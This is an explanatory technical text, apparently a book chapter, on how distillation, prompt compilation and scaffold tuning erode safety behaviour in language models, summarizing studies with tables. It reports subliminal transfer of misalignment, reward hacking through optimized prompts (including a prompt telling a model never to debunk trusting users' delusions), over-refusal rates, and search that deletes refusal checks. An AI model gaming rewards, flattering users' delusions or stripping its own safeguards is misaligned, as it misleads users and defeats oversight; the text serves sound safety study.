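The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085.

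In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text, with the loss $-\log q(y)$ for each token $y$ the teacher wrote. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works with models that a company offers only through a paid interface. In *on-policy distillation*, a newer variant of the first form, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it.

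Both losses push on a token in the same simple way. Let $z_v$ be the student's raw score for token $v$, before the software converts scores to probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = q(v) - p(v),$$

where, for written answers, $p(v)$ is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for all others. Suppose that on a cooking question the student gives a word that opens a refusal a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.001. Training lowers the word's score. Only a request that the teacher would refuse pushes that score up strongly, and harmless data contain none. The student gets thousands of small pushes away from refusing and almost no information about when to refuse. The same weights also handle harmful requests, so the pushes can spread to those. The general name for this kind of loss is *catastrophic forgetting*.

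### Distillation on harmless instructions

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three students with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Each learned from a larger model in its own family on 15,000 ordinary instructions, with the KL loss and the loss on reference answers weighted equally. Some training runs used the *chat template*, the special markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and others used plain text. All the tests used the chat template, as a deployed product would. Each cell below gives the attack success rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, in that order.

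| Student | Before | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% / 26.7% | 29.8% / 27.4% | 39.8% / 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% / 16.0% | 14.3% / 19.2% | 19.6% / 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% / 36.3% | 17.8% / 34.9% | 30.8% / 41.0% |

Plain text did less damage than the chat template, but the student also learned less from it. The Llama student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat template.

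The teacher may not be the main cause of the safety loss. Fine-tuning on the same data in the chat template, but without a teacher, brought the Qwen student to 31.9% on HarmBench and the Gemma student to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench, about the same as distillation. Only the Llama student did much worse with a teacher (39.8% on HarmBench, against 22.5% without one).

In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, the Gemma model's rate on SORRY-Bench reached 51.4% only when both the student and the teacher used the chat template. It was 18.3% when only the student used the template and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The Llama student's HarmBench rate was also near its starting level whenever the two templates differed. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that the student's template drives the loss of safety behavior. A mismatch may make the distillation less effective, in which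 case it would protect safety by preventing learning.

### Training on a safer model's refusals

If harmless data carry too little information about refusals, one remedy is to distill the refusals themselves. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three student models on the answers of a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The students were then tested on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts.

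| Student | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70% → 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 61% → 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92% → 87% |

Repeated runs confirmed the rises for Gemma and Qwen. The rise for Llama could easily have been due to chance, although that model gave fewer safe replies and more unusable ones.

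Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's style. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful accounts of controversial history or skillful handling of an unsafe role-play. A large model can discuss such matters without doing harm, but a small one trained on these examples may learn to engage with the request without learning where to stop. When the team removed the boundary cases, two of the students improved, which supports this explanation, though the loss in math remained. The result also shows that an answer labeled "safe" can still be poor training data.

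### Students of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often make small ones by fine-tuning an existing model on a larger model's written reasoning, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 open models and reports a systematic loss of safety in those trained on R1's reasoning. The worst case was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, tested with an attack that adds text to the request to imitate the start of a chain of reasoning. The attack's success rate rose from 7.9% to 58.6% after the fine-tuning.

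The word "systematic" needs two qualifications. Some students, including Qwen3-8B, resisted this attack better after distillation. Also, a reply counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe, so a reasoning model could fail in two ways and its predecessor in only one. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model in the same study, 13.3% of replies on one benchmark had unsafe final answers, but 21.9% counted as unsafe under the combined rule. The rule could explain many smaller jumps, but not one of 50 points.

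*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) scored only final answers and measured other behaviors as well as refusals. The table compares averages for distilled reasoning models with those for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
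| Private data leaked, after examples that encourage it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private data leaked, after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |

Privacy improved, but stereotyping doubled and over-refusal rose sixtyfold, so no single safety score would describe these models well. The share of safe replies to a set of adversarial prompts also fell from 80% to 20%.

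Kini and colleagues suggest monitoring the KL divergence between the new model and the instruction-tuned one as a warning sign. On neutral toxicity prompts, the divergence was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning. Average toxicity, however, was 20% for the distilled group and 31% for the reinforcement learning group, so the size of the divergence is a poor guide to its effect on toxicity. The baseline is also imperfect because the distilled model in that measurement started from a mathematics model, so the divergence compares it with a related model rather than with its own starting point.

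### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of transfer called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a student model on them, and the student also began to name owls as its favorite animal. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

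Their explanation depends on *shared initialization*, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that both start at $\theta_0$ and that earlier training moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, with $\eta$ the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

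$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the input, so imitating the teacher on random digits tends to pull the student toward everything the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes differ from the teacher's and the argument fails. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory also covers only a single step, while real training takes thousands.

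Later experiments mostly agree that sharing a starting point makes the effect much stronger.

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher with extra training in counting letters. Its answers to ordinary instructions raised the accuracy of a student built on the same model by 16.8 points, but did nothing for a Nemotron student.
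- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, up from zero.

The teacher and student don't strictly need to start from the same weights, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes, which can't share weights.

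Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small add-on to frozen weights (a method called LoRA), not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt from its training and in 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the paper's title is too strong. Still, because the effect is sensitive to the prompt, a test under the wrong system prompt could miss an inherited trait.

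### Filtering the data and vetting the teacher

A preference for owls is harmless, and strings of digits are unusual training data for a product. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a situation closer to the supplier's. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and engineering questions. The training data included only correct answers and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The student models came from other model families or an earlier Qwen generation.

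On a benchmark that makes a model choose between its goal and a stated risk to people, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31% of cases, compared with 46% for the student of the unmodified teacher and 59% for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher. On HarmBench, however, the harm-accepting teacher's student complied with 20.5% of harmful requests and the unmodified teacher's student with 21.0%, so a test suite made up only of harmful requests would have missed the difference between them. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher. Tang and Yen also built these teachers to differ, so ordinary teachers may pass on much less.

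A keyword filter could not have caught the difference, because the data contained nothing objectionable. Having another model reword the answers did not remove it either. Ignoring the 2% of tokens on which the two teachers would have chosen differently shrank the gap between their students by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for a Granite one. But finding those tokens requires a second teacher with the opposite disposition, which a supplier with one doubtful teacher doesn't have.

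For agents, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar transfer from action records that the researchers had cleaned of telltale keywords. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed to a student of the same origin more strongly through on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the text, than through written answers. Filtering is still a sensible defense against openly harmful examples, but it can't replace safety tests of the teacher, and those tests have to cover more than refusals.

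### Safety examples from the student itself

Developers usually try to keep a student safe by training it on harmful requests paired with safe answers, during distillation or afterward. The results depend heavily on where the answers come from and how the student learns from them. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned the unmodified teacher's Qwen student on answers from a public safety dataset, its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 21% to 60%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead lowered it to 7%. The same training only slightly narrowed the gap in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students.

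*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes the safe answers from the student model itself. The method repairs reasoning models that have lost safety behavior, on the assumption that such a model can often still recognize a harmful request.

1. Freeze a copy of the student.
2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt that says it is harmful and that the model should refuse. Give the harmless prompts without this instruction.
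3. Collect the copy's reasoning and answers, and discard any that a separate guard model labels unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, without the added instruction.

The argument for this method again uses KL divergence, now between whole answers. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen student's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the share of its answers that the guard accepts. Let $p^+_{\text{ref}}$ be the same distribution restricted to accepted answers and rescaled to sum to 1. For any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

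$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the change the student must make to become safe. The second is extra change, which is zero only if $r$ is the student's own mix of safe answers.

Suppose a student gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, a short refusal 15% and a long refusal 5%. Then $\alpha = 0.2$, and making it always refuse requires a KL divergence of at least $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ from the original student. The original student's refusals are 75% short and 25% long. If a teacher's data contain 25% short and 75% long refusals, the student must also change its style, which adds about 0.55 to the divergence. The added instruction in step 2 can shift the mix too, so Lee and colleagues prove an advantage over a teacher only if that shift is small enough. A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that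 the student keeps its abilities.

The experimental results are encouraging. Each cell gives the share of harmful replies on HarmBench, the share of harmless requests refused, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35% / 0.4% / 76% | 52% / 0.4% / 68% |
| SafeChain: answers from the full R1 | 41% / 1.2% / 79% | 45% / 1.6% / 64% |
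| STAR-1: 1,000 selected teacher answers | 24% / 6.8% / 79% | 21% / 12.0% / 65% |
| ThinkSafe: the student's own answers | 9% / 1.2% / 78% | 27% / 1.6% / 68% |

On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 gave fewer harmful replies than ThinkSafe but refused many more harmless requests and lost some reasoning ability. The instruction in step 2 is essential. Without it, filtering the student's normal answers didn't improve Qwen3-8B's safety score, because the filter kept mostly prompts that the model already handled well.

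One weakness is that versions of the same guard, Llama Guard 3, both chose the training answers and scored the replies for harm, so the student may have learned some harmful behavior that the guard misses. ThinkSafe also can't get safe answers from a student that never learned to give them. If the student did learn, the supplier could mix its safe answers into the distillation data, or use chance-constrained fine-tuning to limit the share of safety prompts on which the student gets worse.

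### The teacher or the former student as reference

Many of the invariants for an optimization step compare the new model with a reference model. In distillation, the reference can be either the teacher or the student before training, and the choice can determine whether the new model passes. Suppose a rule allows the rate of unsafe replies to rise by at most two percentage points. The first row below uses the multilingual results of Zhang and colleagues, and the second is invented.

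| Case | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Against the teacher | Against the former student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.1% | 12.5% | 13.9% | Fails (+10.8) | Passes (+1.4) |
| Invented | 4.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | Passes (−1.0) | Fails (+2.5) |

In the first case, distillation did little damage, but the student is still far less safe than its teacher. In the second, the student was fairly safe before distillation and lost most of that safety, but comparing it with its teacher hides the loss because the teacher is unsafe too.

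Keeping a student similar to its pre-distillation version can be good or bad, depending on how that version behaved. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, distilled safety reasoning from seven teachers into six students. The students' unsafe replies tended to be those most similar to the pre-distillation version's behavior. Choosing the reply least similar to that version, out of eight, cut attack success rates by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks but somewhat reduced general ability. This fits with ThinkSafe, which keeps the student close to its earlier version only within the set of safe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang also found that safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students, so a student needs its own safety tests even when its teacher tested well.

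A reviewer deciding whether a replacement may go into service should compare it with the system it replaces. For the retailer, that is the teacher, the large model with the 0.5% violation rate. If a company distills new skills into a small model that already serves customers, the reviewer should compare the new version with the small model as it was before the distillation. The absolute limit of 1% applies in both cases.

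The supplier should still test the small model before distillation, to help explain any failure afterward. If the model broke the rules in 0.5% of conversations before distillation and 3% afterward, distillation caused the increase, and different data or a constraint may prevent it. If the rate was already 3% before distillation, a method that only preserves the model's behavior won't bring it below 1%.

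## Prompt compilation: searching for better instructions

The retailer's next step, prompt compilation, tries different wordings of the system prompt and scores the results. Unlike distillation and quantization, it does not change the model's weights.

### A prompt as compiled output

DSPy is a widely used framework for building programs from language model calls. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) describes how it replaces hand-written prompts. The programmer writes a *signature*, which names the inputs and outputs of a step, such as "question -> answer". A *module* turns the signature into a prompt and calls the model. An *optimizer* takes the program, some example tasks and a metric, and searches for worked examples or instructions that improve the program's score on the metric. DSPy's developers call this search compiling.

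Prompt compilation is only loosely comparable to ordinary compilation. A program compiled by CompCert may only do what its source program could have done, but "question -> answer" specifies almost nothing that the new prompt must preserve.

DSPy's simplest optimizers run the program on training tasks, keep the runs that the metric accepts, and add them to the prompt as examples. MIPROv2 also searches over instructions:

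1. Propose: collect examples from successful runs, and have a language model write several candidate instructions.
2. Run: try one combination of instruction and examples on a sample of tasks.
3. Score: apply the metric to the results.
4. Keep: record the score, use all the scores so far to estimate which untried combination looks most promising, and return the best one at the end.

Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, used MIPROv2 to improve a basic instruction for spotting faulty data-analysis code. Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 37% to 74%. They also had another DSPy optimizer add examples to a more detailed prompt. Optimizing for accuracy produced a prompt that was 82% accurate and caught 95% of the faulty code. Optimizing instead for the share of faulty code caught raised that share to 96% but lowered accuracy to 70%.

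Content filters can make it hard to include harmful requests in such a search. When Lemos and colleagues tried to optimize a jailbreak detector on Microsoft's Azure service, the service's filter blocked so many prompts that they gave up on optimizing the instruction and only selected examples.

### GEPA and its Pareto front

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, has a language model study the failures before it proposes a new prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe the loop:

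1. Start with a pool that contains one prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of tasks (ten in their experiments).
3. Show a second model the prompt, the tasks, the replies and the scores, and ask it for a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, test it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

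The Pareto front determines which prompt GEPA picks in step 2. GEPA treats every validation task as a separate objective, considers only prompts with the best score on at least one task, and favors those that lead on many. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on one early success.

This front does not protect safety, because it compares prompts by their score on each task and has no separate measure of safety. If a prompt leads the system to close a difficult conversation by paying an unapproved refund, that prompt gets the best score on the task and is added to the front.

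Adding safety tests to the task list only partly solves this. Suppose the validation set has 48 ordinary conversations and two fraud attempts, and the system scores one point for each ordinary conversation it closes and each fraud attempt it refuses. Prompt A closes 37 ordinary conversations and refuses both fraud attempts, for 39 points. Prompt B closes 40 and helps with both frauds, for 40 points. Both can be on the front, but GEPA returns B because its total is higher. If fraud attempts are equally rare in the training tasks, about two-thirds of the ten-task batches in step 4 contain none.

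### Checks that trigger a retry

Singhvi and colleagues made an early attempt to write constraints into the program itself. They added two statements to DSPy, *Assert* and *Suggest*, each with an error message and a condition that code can test. For example, a programmer might require a search query to be shorter than 100 characters. If the condition fails, DSPy calls the model again, with the failed output and the error message added to the prompt. After a set number of failures, Assert stops the program, while Suggest logs a warning and lets the program continue.

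The checks also affect compilation. Without them, an optimizer may keep a run that reached the right answer through a faulty intermediate step, and the model then learns that step from the compiled prompt. The checks require such runs to be corrected before the optimizer can keep them. The optimizer can also include failed attempts and their corrections as examples, which makes the model more likely to meet the checks' requirements even when they are turned off at run time.

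Singhvi and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo on four tasks. In one of them, the model had to write quiz questions in a specified format, and retries raised the share in the right format from 38% to 99%. Another task, writing short tweets that answer a question, shows what compilation can do to properties other than the main score:

| Version | Engaging | Faithful to the source | Overall quality |
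|---|---|---|---|
| Not compiled, no checks | 32% | 79% | 30.5 |
| Compiled, no checks | 2% | 66% | 32.8 |
| Compiled with checks | 73% | 75% | 42.9 |
| Compiled and run with checks | 85% | 68% | 45.0 |

Ordinary compilation slightly improved overall quality but made the tweets less accurate and almost never engaging. Adding the checks raised engagement above its original level, but faithfulness stayed below its earlier 79%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that some suggestions conflict and that a retry satisfying one can therefore violate another.

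DSPy has since dropped both statements. From version 2.6 on, according to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, their replacements are *BestOfN* and *Refine*, which take a scoring function and a threshold instead of a pass-or-fail condition. A third-party guide, skills.sh's *dspy-refine*, reports that Refine returns the best output it found even if none reaches the threshold. If that is right, Refine works more like Suggest than Assert, and an engineer who needs the program to stop when no output reaches the threshold has to add that check.

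### What a runtime check preserves

A hard check on a structural rule, such as the $200 refund limit, holds under any prompt. It has to run before the payment, because a retry can't reverse it.

Rules about the content of replies are harder to enforce, because the judge that checks the replies makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of the agent's replies break a rule and the judge misses one violation in five. Then 95% of attempts are acceptable, 4% contain violations the judge catches, and 1% contain violations it misses. If the program retries until a reply passes, and the attempts are independent, violations make up 1/96 of the delivered replies, or about 1%.

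Now suppose a prompt compiler selects a prompt under which half the replies break the rule. On each attempt, 50% of replies are acceptable, and the check catches 40% and misses 10%. Violations make up 10/60 of the delivered replies, or about 17%. The check hasn't changed and every delivered reply has passed it, but the violation rate is 16 times as high. A runtime check therefore doesn't remove the need to measure how the model behaves under each new prompt.

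### Prompt search with explicit limits

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) searches for the prompt with the best task score among those that keep every constrained measure within its limit. Each of these measures can have its own test set, which matters for safety because the ordinary tasks may contain no harmful requests.

CAPO (Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization) ranks prompts by the Lagrangian, with one multiplier per limit. In the main experiments, a search takes up to six rounds:

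1. Run every prompt in the pool on the tasks and on each limit's test set.
2. Pick four prompts at random, favoring those with high scores.
3. Have one model summarize each prompt's failures, grouped by limit. Give the summary and the multipliers to another model, which writes two new versions of the prompt.
4. Test the new prompts and find the one with the highest score in the enlarged pool.
5. Use that prompt's costs to update each multiplier, and keep the six best prompts.

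The multipliers start at 1, are capped at 10, and follow the usual update with a step size of 4. If an agent makes 141% more tool calls than the reference solution against a limit of 105%, the excess is 0.36 and the multiplier rises to $1 + 4 \times 0.36 = 2.44$. If the agent also fails to refuse 7% of harmful requests against a limit of 5%, the excess is only 0.02 and the multiplier for that limit rises to 1.08. With these settings, a safety rate slightly over its limit has little influence on the ranking, so an engineer would need to rescale it.

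Dong and colleagues also prove a convergence result, but for an idealized version of the problem in which prompts are points in a continuous space and the score is strongly concave. The result doesn't guarantee that any particular prompt meets the limits.

### CAPO's results on agents

The main test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Pairing each company's tasks with two agents, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, gave six settings. CAPO's prompts met every limit in all six. The unoptimized prompt, GEPA and an older optimizer called APO each did so in one, and MOPO, which ranks prompts by a Pareto front over the reward and the costs, did so in none. All the optimizers received the same cost measurements. CAPO's prompts also completed more tasks than the unoptimized prompt in four settings, as many in one and fewer in one.

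The six-against-one result is less decisive than it looks. The airline test had only 20 tasks, and the other two had 40 each. With GPT-5-mini on the airline tasks, CAPO's excess tool use was 104.9%, just under the 105% limit, with a standard error of about nine points. Some of the failures were also narrow. MOPO's telecom prompt for GPT-5-mini was 16 characters over the length limit but met the other two limits. A variant of CAPO that samples its parent prompts differently met all the limits in only three settings.

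These limits covered tool calls, prompt length and transfers to a human, and none concerned safety. Some were loose, such as the telecom limit for GPT-5-mini, which allowed three and a half times as many tool calls as the reference solution.

A limit on transfers may even make the agent less safe. On the airline tasks, CAPO cut GPT-5-mini's transfers from 35 to 5 per 100 conversations, and one of the optimized prompts tells the agent to try to resolve requests itself before escalating. The furniture retailer would have to check that fewer transfers didn't mean fewer human approvals of large refunds.

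Dong and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting, and they call this version DCAPO. The small model learned first from CAPO's successful edits and then by reinforcement learning, while the agent's weights stayed fixed. DCAPO met all the limits in all three domains with Qwen agents of 8 and 32 billion weights. Training the agent's own weights with fixed penalties met all the limits in four of the six combinations of domain and agent, whether the penalties were loose or strict. Under the strict penalties, the larger agent solved none of the airline tasks, compared with 15% before training and 20% to 25% with DCAPO.

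### Refusals before and after optimization

A separate chatbot test did include safety. The optimizers maximized accuracy on grade-school math while keeping failures to refuse harmful requests at or below 5% and refusals of harmless requests at or below 12%. The test also set limits on long answers and on mistakes in counting letters. The safety and over-refusal tests each had 128 prompts.

| Prompt | Math solved | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused | All limits met? |
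|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% | No |
| APO | 88.3% | 1.6% | 12.5% | No |
| GEPA | 92.2% | 0.8% | 15.6% | No |
| MOPO | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | No |
| CAPO variant | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% | Yes |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% | Yes |

CAPO's main version improved both kinds of refusal. APO missed the over-refusal limit with 16 refusals, one more than allowed. CAPO's variant let four harmful requests through instead of one and still passed, because a fixed limit of 5% allows a safe starting prompt to get worse.

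A prompt that meets the limit on 128 test requests may still have a true failure rate above it. A prompt with a true failure rate of 5% would produce four or fewer failures about 23% of the time, so the variant's result is weak evidence that its true rate is below 5%. Zero failures is much stronger evidence, since a prompt with a true rate above 2.3% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. These inferences apply only to harmful requests like those in the test, which came from one collection.

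Every optimizer in this comparison received the safety measurements, so the figures don't show what happens when a compiler receives only a task score. They also don't show how a prompt affects an agent's response to harmful requests, since an agent can take actions as well as write text.

### Noisy measurements and limits out of reach

Real measurements of safety contain judging errors. To test how such errors affect CAPO, Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs it used to update the multipliers and to decide which prompts met the limits. The final prompts broke a limit in two of the three domains when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, or 50 percentage points, and in all three when it was 2. Those are high noise levels, but CAPO still ranked prompts using the exact costs, which wouldn't be available in a real deployment. The experiment also didn't test a judge that consistently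 misses violations. If a judge misses half of them, a prompt that appears to meet a 1% limit may have a true violation rate of 2%.

Of the four step sizes tested, only the default met all the limits on both the airline and telecom tasks.

If no prompt meets the limits, the search still returns the highest-scoring one, whereas a Seldonian algorithm would return "No Solution Found". When Dong and colleagues lowered the airline limit on excess tool calls to 50%, the multiplier rose to its cap of 10, but the final prompt still had an excess of 92%. Transfers to a human also rose to 95 per 100 conversations, above the usual limit of 35. An engineer therefore has to check the returned prompt against every limit before using it, preferably on new test cases.

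### Faulty rewards in plain English

CAPO addresses costs that somebody has thought to measure. Biddulph and Carroll studied what happens when the score itself rewards bad behavior, and whether a person could tell by reading the optimized prompt. They built three settings with faulty rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward goes to that answer.
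- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, and their chat history shows whether they trust AI uncritically. The reward favors agreeing with trusting users and giving skeptical users a sensible answer.
- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases and then has to criticize its own chain. The judge reads the criticism, so honest criticism lowers the score.

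Qwen3-30B-A3B did the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took turns rewriting the prompt. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen's weights on the same rewards, then looked for the strategy in its written reasoning.

Most prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy openly. One sycophancy prompt divided users into believers and skeptics and instructed the model never to debunk a believer's idea. With it, the model endorsed trusting users' delusions 92% of the time. The trained models' reasoning was less revealing, especially on word chains. When exploitation was frequent, a judge found the strategy stated in the prompt in 93% of cases and in the trained models' reasoning in 1%.

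The 93% comes from runs in which the rewriting model had instructions to look for exploits. Without those instructions, only one word-chain run exploited the reward often, and its prompts stated the strategy in 32% of cases. Biddulph and Carroll think safety training made the rewriting models reluctant to suggest exploits. This reluctance may offer some protection in ordinary prompt compilation, but it didn't help on the hinted questions, where GEPA found the exploit about as easily without the extra instructions.

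The comparison also favors prompts by design, because all three exploits are simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to be more revealing than reasoning for complex exploits, such as those in programming tasks.

### Editing out the bad strategy

Once a strategy is in the prompt as text, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro remove the harmful instructions and leave the rest. In all three settings, the model exploited the reward less often and scored higher on what the task was meant to measure.

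On word chains, the model had avoided honest self-criticism in 47% of cases under the optimized prompts. Editing the prompts reduced this to 25% when the editor had a description of the specific exploit, but only to 43% when it had a general definition of exploiting a reward. This was partly because the editor with the general definition had no information that users had asked for a critique, so it didn't treat an instruction to omit the critique as a problem. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

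Some edited prompts still encouraged exploitation indirectly. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader would notice such wording.

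### Whether readable prompts are easier to certify

A reviewer can read a prompt in a few minutes and compare it line by line with the approved version, which isn't possible for a change to billions of weights. Shorter prompts are even easier to review. Biddulph and Carroll could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the exploit was stated in the shorter prompts about as often as in the originals.

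But a reviewer can't tell from reading a prompt how often the model will follow it. In one version of the hinted questions, the optimized system prompt instructed the model to repeat an earlier wrong answer, while the user's message instructed it not to rely on its earlier response. Deleting the user's instruction raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87 with no change to the system prompt.

Reading the prompt also doesn't reveal problems that are already in the weights. In an early version of the word-chain task, Qwen rarely criticized its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Similarly, if distillation has already weakened the refusals of the retailer's model, a compiler doesn't need to add an instruction to comply with harmful requests, and the prompt could look harmless to a reviewer even though the agent is unsafe.

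Missing instructions are easy to overlook as well. If a compiler deletes a safety rule, the new prompt may contain nothing objectionable, so the reviewer has to compare it with the old one to notice the deletion. Reading a new prompt can therefore reveal reasons to reject it, but isn't enough to approve it.

For the retailer, a line-by-line comparison would show that the compiler had shortened the paragraph on refunds. The reviewer could quickly restore the old paragraph, but nobody would have tested it with the new text around it, so the edited prompt would need its own run through the test conversations.

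## Agent scaffold tuning: rewriting the code around the model

In its last step, the retailer tuned the scaffold, and the tuning removed the model call that checked refunds. A prompt compiler can delete the text of a safety rule, but a scaffold tuner can also delete the code that enforces it.

### How software searches for a better scaffold

*AFlow* (2024) treats a scaffold as a workflow whose nodes are model calls connected by ordinary code. The search can also use ready-made groups of nodes called operators. For example, the Ensemble operator collects several answers and picks one, and the Review & Revise operator has a model criticize an answer and rewrite it.

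AFlow uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of candidates and spends most of its effort on the promising branches:

1. Pick a workflow from the tree, usually one with a high score.
2. Have a language model change its code or prompts.
3. Run the new workflow on a set of tasks and score the results.
4. Add it to the tree, so that later rounds can build on it.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes a 20-round search that cost about $44 and produced a Python script. The script drafts an answer, refines it and then runs a verification step.

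Newer systems let a coding agent edit the whole program. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) used Claude Code, which reads the source code, scores and logs of earlier versions (a median of 82 files per round) and then writes a new version. The agent can change how many model calls the program makes, which model gets each request, and whether anything checks the answer. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a search may raise the pass rate by relaxing a verification step.

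### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how AFlow affects refusals. They started with a scaffold that made a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and ran the search for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, without changing the model's weights. They then tested the original scaffold and the best new one on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs.

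| RedCode-Gen result | Original scaffold | After AFlow | After AFlow, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

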